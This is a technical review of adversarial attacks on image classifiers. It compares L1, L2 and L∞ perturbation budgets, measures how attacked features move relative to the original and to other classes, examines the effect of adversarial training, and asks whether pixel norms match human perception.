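| Model | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ | FGSM, L2 | FGSM, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.686 | 0.587 | 0.833 | 0.618 |
| L2-trained | 0.981 | 0.751 | 0.982 | 0.780 |
| L∞-trained | 0.989 | 0.822 | 0.991 | 0.837 |

The L∞ attack gave the lower correlation in all six comparisons, even on the model trained to resist L∞ attacks. Garaev and colleagues warn that testing a model only with L2 attacks may give a false sense of security.

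But the L∞ attack had a much larger budget. Its limit of 0.025 permits an L2 size of up to $0.025 \times 55.4 = 1.39$, over five times the L2 attack's budget. In a second comparison, Garaev and colleagues raised the L∞ budget to 0.25, which permits an L2 size 55 times the L2 attack's budget and lets every colour value change by up to a quarter of its range. The correlations under PGD then fell to between 0.46 and 0.60.

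### How much of the gap comes from size?

A single linear unit computes $w \cdot x$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes its output by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. The largest possible change depends on which norm limits $\delta$, and we can calculate it exactly for each norm.

- Under an L∞ budget, each $\delta_i$ can reach $\epsilon$ whatever the others do. The best choice gives every entry the sign of its weight, and the output moves by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, or $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$.
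- Under an L2 budget, the best choice is parallel to $w$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The output moves by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$.
- Under an L1 budget, the best choice spends everything on the largest weight. The output moves by $\epsilon \max_i |w_i|$, or $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_\infty$.

The norm that multiplies $\epsilon$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) applies the same rule to a whole network by replacing $w$ with the gradient of the loss, which makes the rule a first-order approximation, accurate for small perturbations. The rule also explains the gains of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 on the toy image. The gradient there, $(1, -2, 2, -4)$, has an L1 norm of 9, an L2 norm of 5 and a largest absolute entry of 4, and multiplying these by the step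 sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 gives the three gains.

Suppose the unit has one weight for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average weight magnitude is then about $0.8\sigma$, and the largest magnitude is about $3.7\sigma$.

| Limit on the attack | Change in the unit's output | Budget of Garaev and colleagues | Change at that budget |
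|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 \approx 2{,}450\,\epsilon\sigma$ | 0.025 | $61\sigma$ |
| L2 | $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2 \approx 55.4\,\epsilon\sigma$ | 0.25 | $13.9\sigma$ |
| L1 | $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_\infty \approx 3.7\,\epsilon\sigma$ | 0.5 | $1.9\sigma$ |

An L2 attack would need a budget of about 1.1 to move this unit as far as an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.025. Garaev and colleagues gave the L2 attack a budget of 0.25, so the choice of budgets alone should make the L∞ attack move the unit about 4.4 times as far.

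If we instead cut the L∞ budget to 0.0045, so that both attacks have an L2 size of 0.25, the L∞ attack moves the unit only 80% as far as the L2 attack. No perturbation of the same L2 size can move a linear unit further than the L2 attack, because the L2 attack is parallel to $w$, the direction that moves the unit furthest for a given L2 size.

#### Do the measured correlations fit?

We can compare this prediction with the correlations by making a simple assumption about how attacks change features. Suppose that the attack adds to each feature direction a change that is uncorrelated with the original value across images, and that the change is $r$ times as large as the ordinary spread between images. The correlation is then

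$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}.$$

| Model | $r$ under PGD, L2 | $r$ under PGD, L∞ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.3 |
| L2-trained | 0.20 | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| L∞-trained | 0.15 | 0.69 | 4.6 |

On both adversarially trained models, the ratio is close to the 4.4 we expect from size alone. The agreement is partly luck, because small differences in a correlation near 1 change $r$ a lot. When Garaev and colleagues ran the L2 attack with 1,000 steps instead of 100, the correlation on the L2-trained model rose from 0.981 to 0.989, which would raise the ratio to 5.9. Even so, we don't need to assume that the L∞ attack is more disruptive for its size to explain these numbers.

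On the regular model, the L∞ attack was several times larger than the L2 attack but changed the features only 1.3 times as much. The L2 attack had already changed the features by about as much as they ordinarily vary between images, so there may have been little room for further change. The change in features levelled off in the same way on VGG-16.

Garaev and colleagues' accuracy results are also evidence against a special role for L∞. On the L∞-trained model, L2 PGD with a budget of 0.5 cut accuracy from 87% to 66.3%, while L∞ PGD with a budget of 0.025 cut it to 68.3%. The L2 attack lowered accuracy slightly more, although its L2 budget was only about a third of the largest L2 distance the L∞ attack could reach. The comparison somewhat favours the L2 attack because it ran for 100 steps and the L∞ attack ran for five.

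The L∞ attack disturbed the features most at the perturbation budgets Garaev and colleagues chose. Their results don't show that it would still do so if the attacks' perturbations were equal in size, and the single-unit calculation gives some reason to expect the opposite.

#### The gap widens with image size

The difference between the two norms also grows with the number of pixels. For $d$ normally distributed weights, $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ times $\lVert w \rVert_2$. An L∞ budget of 0.025 therefore matches an L2 budget of about 7.7 on a 224 × 224 colour image, compared with 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

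Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the effect of an L∞ attack grows like $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, $\epsilon m n$, would make the effect proportional to $n$ if the average weight magnitude $m$ stayed fixed. But developers start networks with smaller weights when units have more inputs, to keep the activations at a steady size, so $m$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the result for untrained networks and tested it on trained ones by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256, copying each pixel to fill the extra space. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, although strong adversarial training flattened the trend.

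### An L1 budget that is too small to test anything

Garaev and colleagues also ran L1 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Accuracy stayed at 91% on the L2-trained model and 87% on the L∞-trained model, the same as without an attack. They cite this as a sign that the models are reasonably stable against L1 attacks.

An L1 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one of the image's 3,072 colour values by half its range, or every value by 0.04 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. In the single-unit calculation, this attack moves the output 1/7 as far as the L2 attack and 1/33 as far as the L∞ attack. The standard L1 budget is 12, and the smallest successful L1 perturbations that Rony and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 had a median size of 3.69.

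L1 attacks can succeed on regular models at a budget of 4, which is eight times 0.5 and a third of the standard budget. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked a regular ResNet-18 with this budget and changed the model's answer on 96% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. Unchanged accuracy at 0.5 therefore shows that the attack was weak, and we can conclude very little about the model from it.

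### Three fair ways to compare attacks

A robustness claim means little unless it specifies both a norm and a limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both in its definition of an adversarial example. To test whether the norm itself changes how far features move, a researcher also has to hold something constant between the attacks. There are at least three options for what to hold constant, and each tests a different question.

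#### Equal L2 size

The simplest way to compare L2 and L∞ attacks is to give their perturbations the same L2 length and measure which attack moves the features further. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.25 corresponds to an L∞ budget of 0.0045, or about 1.1 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

At equal L2 size, the L2 attack has an advantage in raising the loss, as it did on the toy image, but an L∞ attack could still move the features further. With a normally distributed gradient, an L∞ perturbation has a component along the gradient equal to 80% of its length and a perpendicular component equal to 60% (the squares of the two add up to 1). The perpendicular component doesn't change the loss to first order, but it may move the features in other directions.

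Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest a general rule for converting budgets, $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The rule assumes that the perturbation is roughly the same size at every pixel. For an L∞ budget of 0.025, it gives an L2 budget of 1.39 and an L1 budget of 77, which is more than six times the standard L1 budget. The rule works much better for L2 than for L1, because an L1 attack concentrates its budget on the values with the largest gradients.

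Attacks may also leave part of their budgets unused, so it is better to match perturbations by the size they actually reach. Shirian and colleagues did this for L1 size. They ran ℓ1-APGD with an extra cap on how far any one value could change, recorded the L1 size of each successful perturbation, and reran the attack on the same image without the cap, using that size as the budget. The two perturbations had to agree in L1 size to within 0.25%.

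On CIFAR-10, the median largest change to any value was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it, and the uncapped attack succeeded on 99% of the images. The effective number of changed values, $\lVert\delta\rVert_1^2 / \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$, had a median of 90 with the cap and 37 without it. At equal L1 size, the uncapped perturbations were therefore about $\sqrt{90/37} \approx 1.6$ times as long in L2 as the capped ones. Attacks matched in L1 can thus differ in L2, and no design can equalise all the norms unless the perturbations are spread in much the same way.

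A matched comparison should rerun each attack at the chosen perturbation size instead of trimming a larger perturbation afterwards. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished L1 perturbations so that no value changed by more than 16/255, only 46.7% of the attacks succeeded. When they enforced the same limit during the attack, 92.2% succeeded, because the attack could compensate by changing other pixels.

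#### Equal success rate

Another option is to adjust the budgets until both attacks fool the model equally often, then compare how far each one moves the features. Garaev and colleagues report similar accuracies for the L∞-trained model under the two attacks (66.3% and 68.3%) when the L2 budget is 0.5, but they measured features at an L2 budget of 0.25.

Two attacks with equal success rates may succeed on different images. An image near the decision boundary needs little feature movement, so a difference in which images each attack succeeds on can look like a difference between norms. Comparing only the images on which both attacks succeed helps avoid this. The budgets should also keep success rates well below 100%, because two attacks that always succeed may differ greatly in size.

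*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* attacks models that predict brain responses to images. It fixes how much the attack must change a model's predictions, rather than the size of the perturbation. Adversarially trained models need larger perturbations to reach that target. The L2 and L∞ attacks gave highly consistent results.

#### The smallest successful perturbation

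The remaining design sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. For each image and each norm, the researcher searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, then measures how far the features have moved. This shows how much feature movement a wrong answer requires when the attacker tries to keep the pixel change small in that norm.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness in L0, L1, L2 and L∞ by running a pool of attacks on each image and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. The results give a curve showing the share of images that a model still classifies correctly at each budget. Two models' curves may cross, so that one model looks stronger at a small budget and the other at a large one. On CIFAR-10, 17 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget varied. A comparison of feature displacement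 at a single budget could be just as unstable.

The search gives only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation, because a better attack might find a smaller one. It also stops close to the point where the model's answer changes. PGD usually goes past that point, so this design can't measure how far an ordinary PGD attack moves the features.

### What adversarial training does to the features

In Garaev and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training made features move much less under attack. With the correlations converted as before, the disturbance from the L2 PGD attack fell from 1.06 on the regular model to 0.20 on the L2-trained model and 0.15 on the L∞-trained model, a five- to sevenfold reduction. The disturbance from the L∞ attack fell less, from 1.38 on the regular model to 0.88 on the L2-trained model and 0.69 on the L∞-trained model.

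Training against one norm partly protected the features against attacks in the other. Under the L2 attack, the L∞-trained model's features moved no more than the L2-trained model's. Under the L∞ attack, the L2-trained model's features moved more than the L∞-trained model's.

The training budgets may explain this. L∞ training used perturbations of up to 0.03 per value, which allows an L2 size of up to 1.66, so both test attacks were within the sizes that model was trained on. L2 training used perturbations with an L2 size of up to 0.5, but the L∞ test attack could reach an L2 size of 1.39, almost three times as much.

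The benefit of adversarial training becomes unreliable far outside the training budgets. With an L∞ budget of 0.25, FGSM gave correlations of 0.346 on the L2-trained model and 0.411 on the L∞-trained model, both below the regular model's 0.422. With five-step PGD at the same budget, the correlations were still higher on the adversarially trained models (0.532 and 0.598) than on the regular model (0.46).

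#### Where in the network the features hold steady

Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, measured the effect at different layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a batch of images is arranged in feature space before and after an attack. They subtract the batch's average features, then take the dot product between the features of every pair of images, once for the originals and once for the attacked versions. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the features doesn't change CKA, so, like SVCCA, it can miss real movement.

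The experiments used 20 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255 against a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with similar tests on two subsets of ImageNet. In the regular networks, similarity stayed high in the early layers (up to a third of the network on the ImageNet subsets) and fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. Adversarial training therefore delays and reduces the disturbance but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* likewise reports that the disturbance grows more slowly from layer to layer in an adversarially trained model.

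Cianfarani and colleagues also compared networks they had trained against different attacks. The features of an L2-trained and an L∞-trained network were about as similar as those of two networks trained against the same attack. This similarity may help explain why protection carries over between L2 and L∞.

#### Fewer switched units

Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied a possible mechanism using a network in which a purely linear part decides which units are on or off, much as ReLU does, and another part computes the output. An attack can change this network's output only by switching units on or off.

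A unit switches when $E \cdot x + p$ changes sign, where $x$ is the image, $E$ is a vector of effective weights and $p$ is a constant. By the dual-norm rule, an L∞ attack of size $\epsilon$ can switch the unit only if $\epsilon \lVert E \rVert_1$ is at least $|E \cdot x + p|$. Training can therefore protect the unit by making $|E \cdot x + p|$ larger relative to $\lVert E \rVert_1$, which moves the images further from the surface where the unit switches.

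On MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3 flipped fewer switches in the adversarially trained networks. The images also lay further from many of these networks' switching surfaces. When Rao and colleagues disabled the units whose surfaces lay furthest from the images, the trained networks lost accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Because accuracy fell on clean images too, the test doesn't isolate these units' contribution to robustness. The networks were also small, with four layers of 128 units in the tests that measured distance to the surfaces.

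### Does the protection extend to L1?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer an explanation for the carry-over between L2 and L∞. For small budgets, adversarial training acts like a penalty on the dual norm of the loss gradient, which is the L1 norm for L∞ training and the L2 norm for L2 training. These two norms were almost perfectly correlated across the CIFAR-10 networks they trained, so lowering one also lowered the other. When they converted the budgets with their rule, L2 and L∞ training gave nearly the same results.

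This result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who stress that robustness under one norm doesn't carry over to others. Different attack budgets probably explain part of the disagreement. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used L∞ attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the standard 8/255, and matched their L2 budgets to these. When budgets are larger and unmatched, the perturbations can go well beyond those the model was trained on.

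L1 attacks differ because their first-order effect depends on the gradient's largest entry, which the other two norms limit only loosely. Suppose a model's gradient has 3,072 entries of 0.01, and training changes one entry to 1 and the rest to 0.005.

| Attack | Norm of the gradient that sets its effect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 30.7 | 16.4 |
| L2 | L2 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| L1 | L∞ | 0.01 | 1 |

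The training nearly halves the effect of an L∞ attack, but it almost doubles the effect of an L2 attack and makes an L1 attack a hundred times as effective. Real training is unlikely to produce such an extreme gradient. Still, the example shows how an L∞-trained model can remain vulnerable to L1 attacks, as the model that Croce and Hein tested did.

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models can be protected against L1 attacks, especially when their training includes them. These studies measure accuracy, not feature displacement, so they show only whether the features moved far enough to change the model's answer. Shirian and colleagues attacked Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which had been trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At an L1 budget of 4, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 12% of the images the model had classified correctly, compared with 96% for the regular ResNet-18.

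L∞ training alone also seems to have helped on ImageNet. At an L1 budget of 20, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 21% of images for an L∞-trained transformer, compared with 64% for a regular transformer and 89% for a regular ResNet-50. The models differ in design as well as training, so the gap may be only partly due to training.

Researchers often summarise robustness to several norms by union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all the attacks. It can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to an existing multi-norm training method, reports the best union accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets:

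| Set | L∞ budget | L2 size that the L∞ budget permits | L2 budget | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Larger | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.5 | 12 |

In both sets, the L∞ and L2 attacks have nearly the same L2 size, unlike the usual pairing of L∞ 8/255 with L2 0.5, so these sets are better for comparing the two norms. The L1 budget is 12 in both sets, so the L1 attack accounts for much more of the difficulty in the smaller set.

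Training against more kinds of attack doesn't always help. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model and measures how further training against one attack changes robustness to others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter an image's meaningful properties instead of adding a small perturbation, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to the norm-limited ones. Over all pairs of attacks, the changes in robustness summed to −0.355, a net loss.

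## Do the moved features end up nearer to the original or to another class?

A classifier's prediction changes when the pre-logits cross the boundary between two classes, so the direction an attack moves them matters as well as the distance. A short move across a nearby boundary can change the prediction when a longer move in another direction does not.

### The shortest move that changes the label

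To close the gap between the logits of the predicted class $j$ and another class $k$, the pre-logits must move an L2 distance of at least $(z_j - z_k)/\lVert v \rVert_2$, where $v = w_k - w_j$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A move of exactly this length is enough only if it points along $v$.

If the gap is 6 and the weight difference has length 1.5, moving the features 4 units along $v$ closes the gap. At 60° to $v$, they have to move 8 units, because only half of the movement is along $v$. Moving them 10 units at right angles to $v$ leaves the gap at 6.

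A sideways move could still let a third class overtake $j$. To find the shortest move to any wrong answer, we compute the ratio for every other class and take the smallest. The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the nearest. For example, if its logit gap is 5 and its weight difference has length 1, it is 5 units away, which is further than $k$.

These are minimum distances. The attacker controls only the pixels, and there may be no allowed image that produces the features at the end of the shortest move.

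Suppose the model assigns another image to class $k$. That image's features lie 8 units from the original's along $v$ and 15 units perpendicular to $v$. The table compares three attacks on the original image, using these two directions as coordinates.

| Attacked features | Distance to the original | Distance to the image of class $k$ | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 9.4 | $j$ |
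| (5, 0) | 5 | 15.3 | $k$ |
| (8, 14) | 16.1 | 1 | $k$ |

The first attack moves the features closer to those of the class $k$ image than to those of the original, but doesn't change the answer. The second changes the answer, but the features remain three times as close to the original's as to those of the class $k$ image. Only the third produces features that resemble those of the class $k$ image.

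#### Pushing for length

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, treat the length and direction of the feature displacement as separate goals. Their attack starts from an existing adversarial image and records how it displaces the features at a chosen layer. It then searches within the same L∞ limit for a new image whose displacement has the largest dot product with the recorded one, which favors a long displacement in roughly the same direction. They point out that features can move further this way with no visible change in the image.

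Huang and colleagues tried this at a middle layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a momentum version of iterated FGSM. The resulting images fooled three other networks more often, with accuracy of 30–38% compared with 34–45% under the momentum attack. But the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.3%, so pushing the features further at that layer made the attack slightly worse at changing the ResNet-18's answers. When they chose a later layer, its accuracy fell to 2.3%.

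### How far is an image from the boundary?

The same formula gives an estimate of how far the pixels must move. For small changes, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the pre-logits by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the pixels to the pre-logits. It therefore reduces the gap by $v \cdot J\delta = (J^\top v) \cdot \delta$, and the shortest perturbation that closes the gap has a length of about

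$$\frac{z_j - z_k}{\lVert J^\top v \rVert_2}.$$

This would be exact if the network were linear, but in a real network $J$ changes as the image moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore apply the formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Estimate the distance to each other class with the formula, and choose the nearest class.
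3. Move the image just far enough to reach that class's estimated boundary.
4. Repeat until the model's answer changes.

In the L∞ version, the L1 norm replaces the L2 norm in the denominator, as the dual-norm rule requires.

On two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% and 3.0% of the image's L2 length. FGSM's averaged 12% and 13% at the smallest budget that made each network misclassify 90% of the images. DeepFool takes the step it estimates to be shortest at each iteration, so it can miss the nearest point on the decision boundary, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. But because its perturbations do change the network's answer, they are at least as long as the true distance to the boundary.

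Garaev and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the mean L2 distance from CIFAR-10 images to the decision boundary in six networks.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| L2 adversarial training | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 1.18 | 0.10 |

In the ResNet-50s, adversarial training moved the boundary seven to eight times as far from the images. In the L∞-trained ResNet-18, however, the boundary was closer to the images than in the regular network.

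Garaev and colleagues found this value suspicious because it was smaller than the perturbations used in training, yet the network still classified 57% of the images correctly under L∞ PGD, compared with 7% for the regular ResNet-18. They therefore questioned DeepFool's reliability.

A rough calculation supports their doubt. Under L2 PGD, the same network classified 55% of the images correctly. If the budget was 0.25, as in their other experiments, and PGD found every adversarial image within that budget, those images lay at least 0.25 from the boundary. The mean over all images would then be at least 0.14, even if every other image lay on the boundary. DeepFool can't understate a distance, so a mean below that implies that either PGD missed many adversarial images or something went wrong in measuring the distances.

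The adversarial training of the ResNet-18s may also have been weak. The L∞-trained ResNet-18 classified 94% of unattacked images correctly, almost matching the regular network's 95%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 classified 87% correctly. Garaev and colleagues trained the ResNet-18s with five PGD steps, whereas the ResNet-50s were trained with 20.

Their paper nevertheless concludes that L∞ adversarial training brings a model's representations closer to its decision boundary, but the ResNet-50 result suggests the opposite. The distances are also measured in pixels, and a distance in pixels doesn't determine the distance in features.

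To see why, take the earlier gap of 6 and weight difference of 1.5, and suppose that the network amplifies the most effective pixel change 20 times along $v$. The features are 4 units from the boundary, and the image is $6/(1.5 \times 20) = 0.2$ units from it. Now suppose that adversarial training halves the gap to 3 and cuts the amplification to 2. The features are then 2 units from the boundary, half as far as before, but the image is $3/(1.5 \times 2) = 1$ unit from it, five times as far as before.

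### What PGD leaves of the original

Ganeshan and colleagues used feature inversion to look for traces of the original image in attacked features. This method searches for an image whose features closely match a given set, with extra terms in the objective that discourage unnatural-looking results. At a late layer of Inception-V3, the image reconstructed from a PGD image's features closely resembled the one reconstructed from the clean image's features. The same was true layer by layer in VGG-16, even though the attack there, PGD-LL, targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

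The paper's own attack, FDA, removed most of the recognisable content from the later layers. FDA and PGD had the same L∞ budget in the feature measurements, so the pixel limit can't explain why the original content survives under PGD. PGD's objective depends only on the model's output, so changes to the features help the attack only when they raise that objective.

The reconstructions show only a few examples, and the terms that favour natural-looking images could hide some of the damage. Ganeshan and colleagues also ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by the model's confidence before and after each attack, using an L∞ budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives mean ranks over the misclassified images.

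| Network | Attack | New answer's rank before the attack | Old answer's rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | PGD-CW | 5 | 22 |
| ResNet-152 | PGD-ML | 21 | 247 |
| ResNet-152 | PGD-LL | 594 | 90 |
| ResNet-152 | FDA | 413 | 380 |
| Inception-V3 | PGD-CW | 22 | 64 |
| Inception-V3 | PGD-ML | 62 | 525 |
| Inception-V3 | PGD-LL | 599 | 92 |
| Inception-V3 | FDA | 550 | 669 |

PGD-CW usually changes the prediction to a class that already ranked near the top, and the original prediction stays fairly high in the ranking. PGD-LL changes it to a very different class, but the original prediction still ranks around 90th. The results for PGD-ML, the closest of the three to ordinary PGD, are harder to reconcile with the claim that attacked features still reflect the original. On Inception-V3, PGD-ML pushes the original prediction down to 525th, about where a random ordering would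 put it.

The reconstructions are consistent with this ranking. A logit measures the features along a single direction, so an attack can push them far against the old class's weight vector while leaving most other directions usable for reconstruction.

The caption experiments support this. Ganeshan and colleagues passed attacked images to Show-and-Tell, a captioning system built on Inception-V3, and scored its captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people. The score was 103 for clean images, 48 for PGD-ML images, 5 for FDA images and 3 for pure noise. They computed these attacks on the original Inception-V3, but Show-and-Tell uses a version trained much further, so part of the surviving score could be due to the attacks transferring poorly. When they attacked the captioning system with full access to it, the score fell from 95 to 32 with PGD-ML and to 4 with FDA.

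About a third of the score therefore remained after a direct PGD attack. This fits with the pre-logits on ResNet-152, which rotated by roughly 51° to 66°, a large change but less than a right angle.

### Features that imitate another image

An attacker can also choose a target for the features. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, by Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), describes an attack that starts with a source image and an unrelated guide image. The attack changes the source so that its features at a chosen layer are as close as possible to the guide's in L2 distance, while no pixel value changes by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. The result still looks like the source to a person. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method that can target any feature vector, even one that doesn't come from a real image.

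Sabour and colleagues mainly attacked the FC7 features of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. These features are the 4,096 activations that enter its final layer. On average, the attack reduced their distance from the guide's features to 12% of the distance between source and guide. By the triangle inequality, their average distance from the source's features must then be between 88% and 112% of the source-guide distance, so they moved about as far from the source as the guide is. In a test with 100 random pairs, CaffeNet never assigned the attacked image to the source's class and assigned it to the guide's class 95% of the time, although the attack didn't use class labels.

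Features in early layers were harder to move toward the guide. With the same pixel limit, the attack on CaffeNet's second convolutional layer left 66% of the original distance to the guide, which is consistent with displacement growing with depth.

#### Why imitation works

The Jacobian account doesn't explain these results well. Sabour and colleagues tested it by optimising the perturbation on a linear approximation of the network around the source image. The resulting features in the real network stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide's features, so the full attack depends on the network's nonlinearity.

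The attack doesn't seem to need a network trained on photographs. In a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, it again left 12% of the distance at FC7, and with ordinary random weights it left 26%. The method failed for many low-resolution or hand-drawn images, including some from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where Sabour and colleagues had to loosen the pixel limit until traces of the guide became visible.

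#### Near one image, but in which class?

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) used the same L2 objective with ten signed-gradient steps, momentum and an L∞ limit of 0.07, about 18 on the 0-to-255 scale. To make the task hard, they took a small library of target-class images and chose the one whose features were furthest from the source image's.

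A DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 99.8% of the attacked images to the target class. A DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet misclassified 98.1% of its attacked images but assigned only 20.1% to the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that because ImageNet has many more classes and boundaries, moving features closer to those of one image in a class is often not enough to enter that class. The ImageNet attack also steered features at an earlier layer, so they passed through more of the network before the output.

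Sabour and colleagues reached the guide image's class far more often on ImageNet with a tighter pixel limit, but they ran up to 500 optimisation steps in some tests and matched features in layers close to the output.

These experiments and the PGD results show that the features' distance from the original and their distance from the wrong class can vary separately, as in the table with classes $j$ and $k$. PGD can change the answer while much of the original remains in the features, and an imitation attack with a similar pixel budget can produce features that nearly match those of an unrelated image. Measuring only the distance from the original doesn't show whether the features have moved close to another class's images or just as far in some other direction.

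### Which images are the attacked features closest to?

Sabour and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of features produced by their imitation attack among the features of ordinary images. At FC7 in CaffeNet, the attacked image's features and the guide image's features had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases, and at least two in common in 95%. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%.

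Sabour and colleagues also tested an older attack that looks for the smallest perturbation producing a chosen wrong label. Its features, by contrast, weren't close even to their nearest neighbour. A normal distribution fitted to the features around that neighbour described the attacked features poorly. FGSM images gave a similar result. These attacks had moved the features across a boundary, but not into a region where ordinary images lie.

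To show how much of the source remained after each attack, the table gives the number of units active for both the source and the attacked image, divided by the number active for at least one of them.

| CaffeNet layer | Imitation attack | Smallest-perturbation label attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

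The imitation attack's features nearly match the guide's at FC7, so 12% is a rough estimate of the overlap between unrelated images at that layer. After the label attack, the features overlap with the source's about three times that much. PGD would probably leave less overlap, because it keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed.

Garaev and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 images by class, with and without PGD, after reducing a ResNet-18's 512 features to the two directions of greatest variation. In the regular network, clean images formed a separate cluster for each class, and PGD mixed the clusters heavily. In the adversarially trained networks, some classes, such as automobiles and trucks, stayed clustered under attack but moved closer together.

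The mixing shows that PGD images don't stay within their own class's cluster. They may still be far from the images of the class the model now predicts, because points that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in the other 510.

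## Does any of these distances match what people see?

A PGD attack can push an image's features towards another class while a person still sees the original object. A distance that matched human vision would be small for every change people overlook and large for every change they notice.

Pixel norms don't reliably match what people see, because they can be large for changes people barely notice and small for changes that are obvious. Suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 colour image is black and the right half is white. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns one white column black, which changes 96 values (32 pixels in three colours) by the full range. The table compares this with two other changes to an image of the same size.

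| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the black–white edge by one pixel | 96 | 9.8 | 1 |
| Change every value by 8/255 | 96 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The shift and the faint noise are equally large in L1, and the noise and the white dot are equally large in L2. A person would probably miss the shift but see the dot at once. In small white lettering, a dot like that could turn a C into an O. Cosine distance also overstates the shift, putting it at 0.032, nearly 20 times the figure for a corner L∞ attack on a typical CIFAR-10 image.

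*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) attributes the mismatch partly to norms treating all pixels alike, while people rely on some pixels more than others, such as those along edges. Removing a few important edges can therefore change what people see even though the distance is small in any norm. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) criticizes L∞ in particular because it ignores how many pixels change, which also affects how visible the change is.

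*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a real example, a handwritten 7 and 9 from MNIST that are only 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 apart in L2. Changing half of an MNIST image's 784 values by 0.25 moves it further, by 98 in L1 and 4.95 in L2, although the digit stays readable. L∞ matches what people see better here, since the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart and the noisy copy is only 0.25 from its original. Goodfellow adds that L1 can do better in other examples.

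### What norms are good for

Researchers need a rule for when an altered image should keep its original label, because they can't ask a person about every image an attack produces. A norm limit is an exact rule that takes little compute to check. The steepest step and the projection in PGD also have simple formulas in L2 and L∞.

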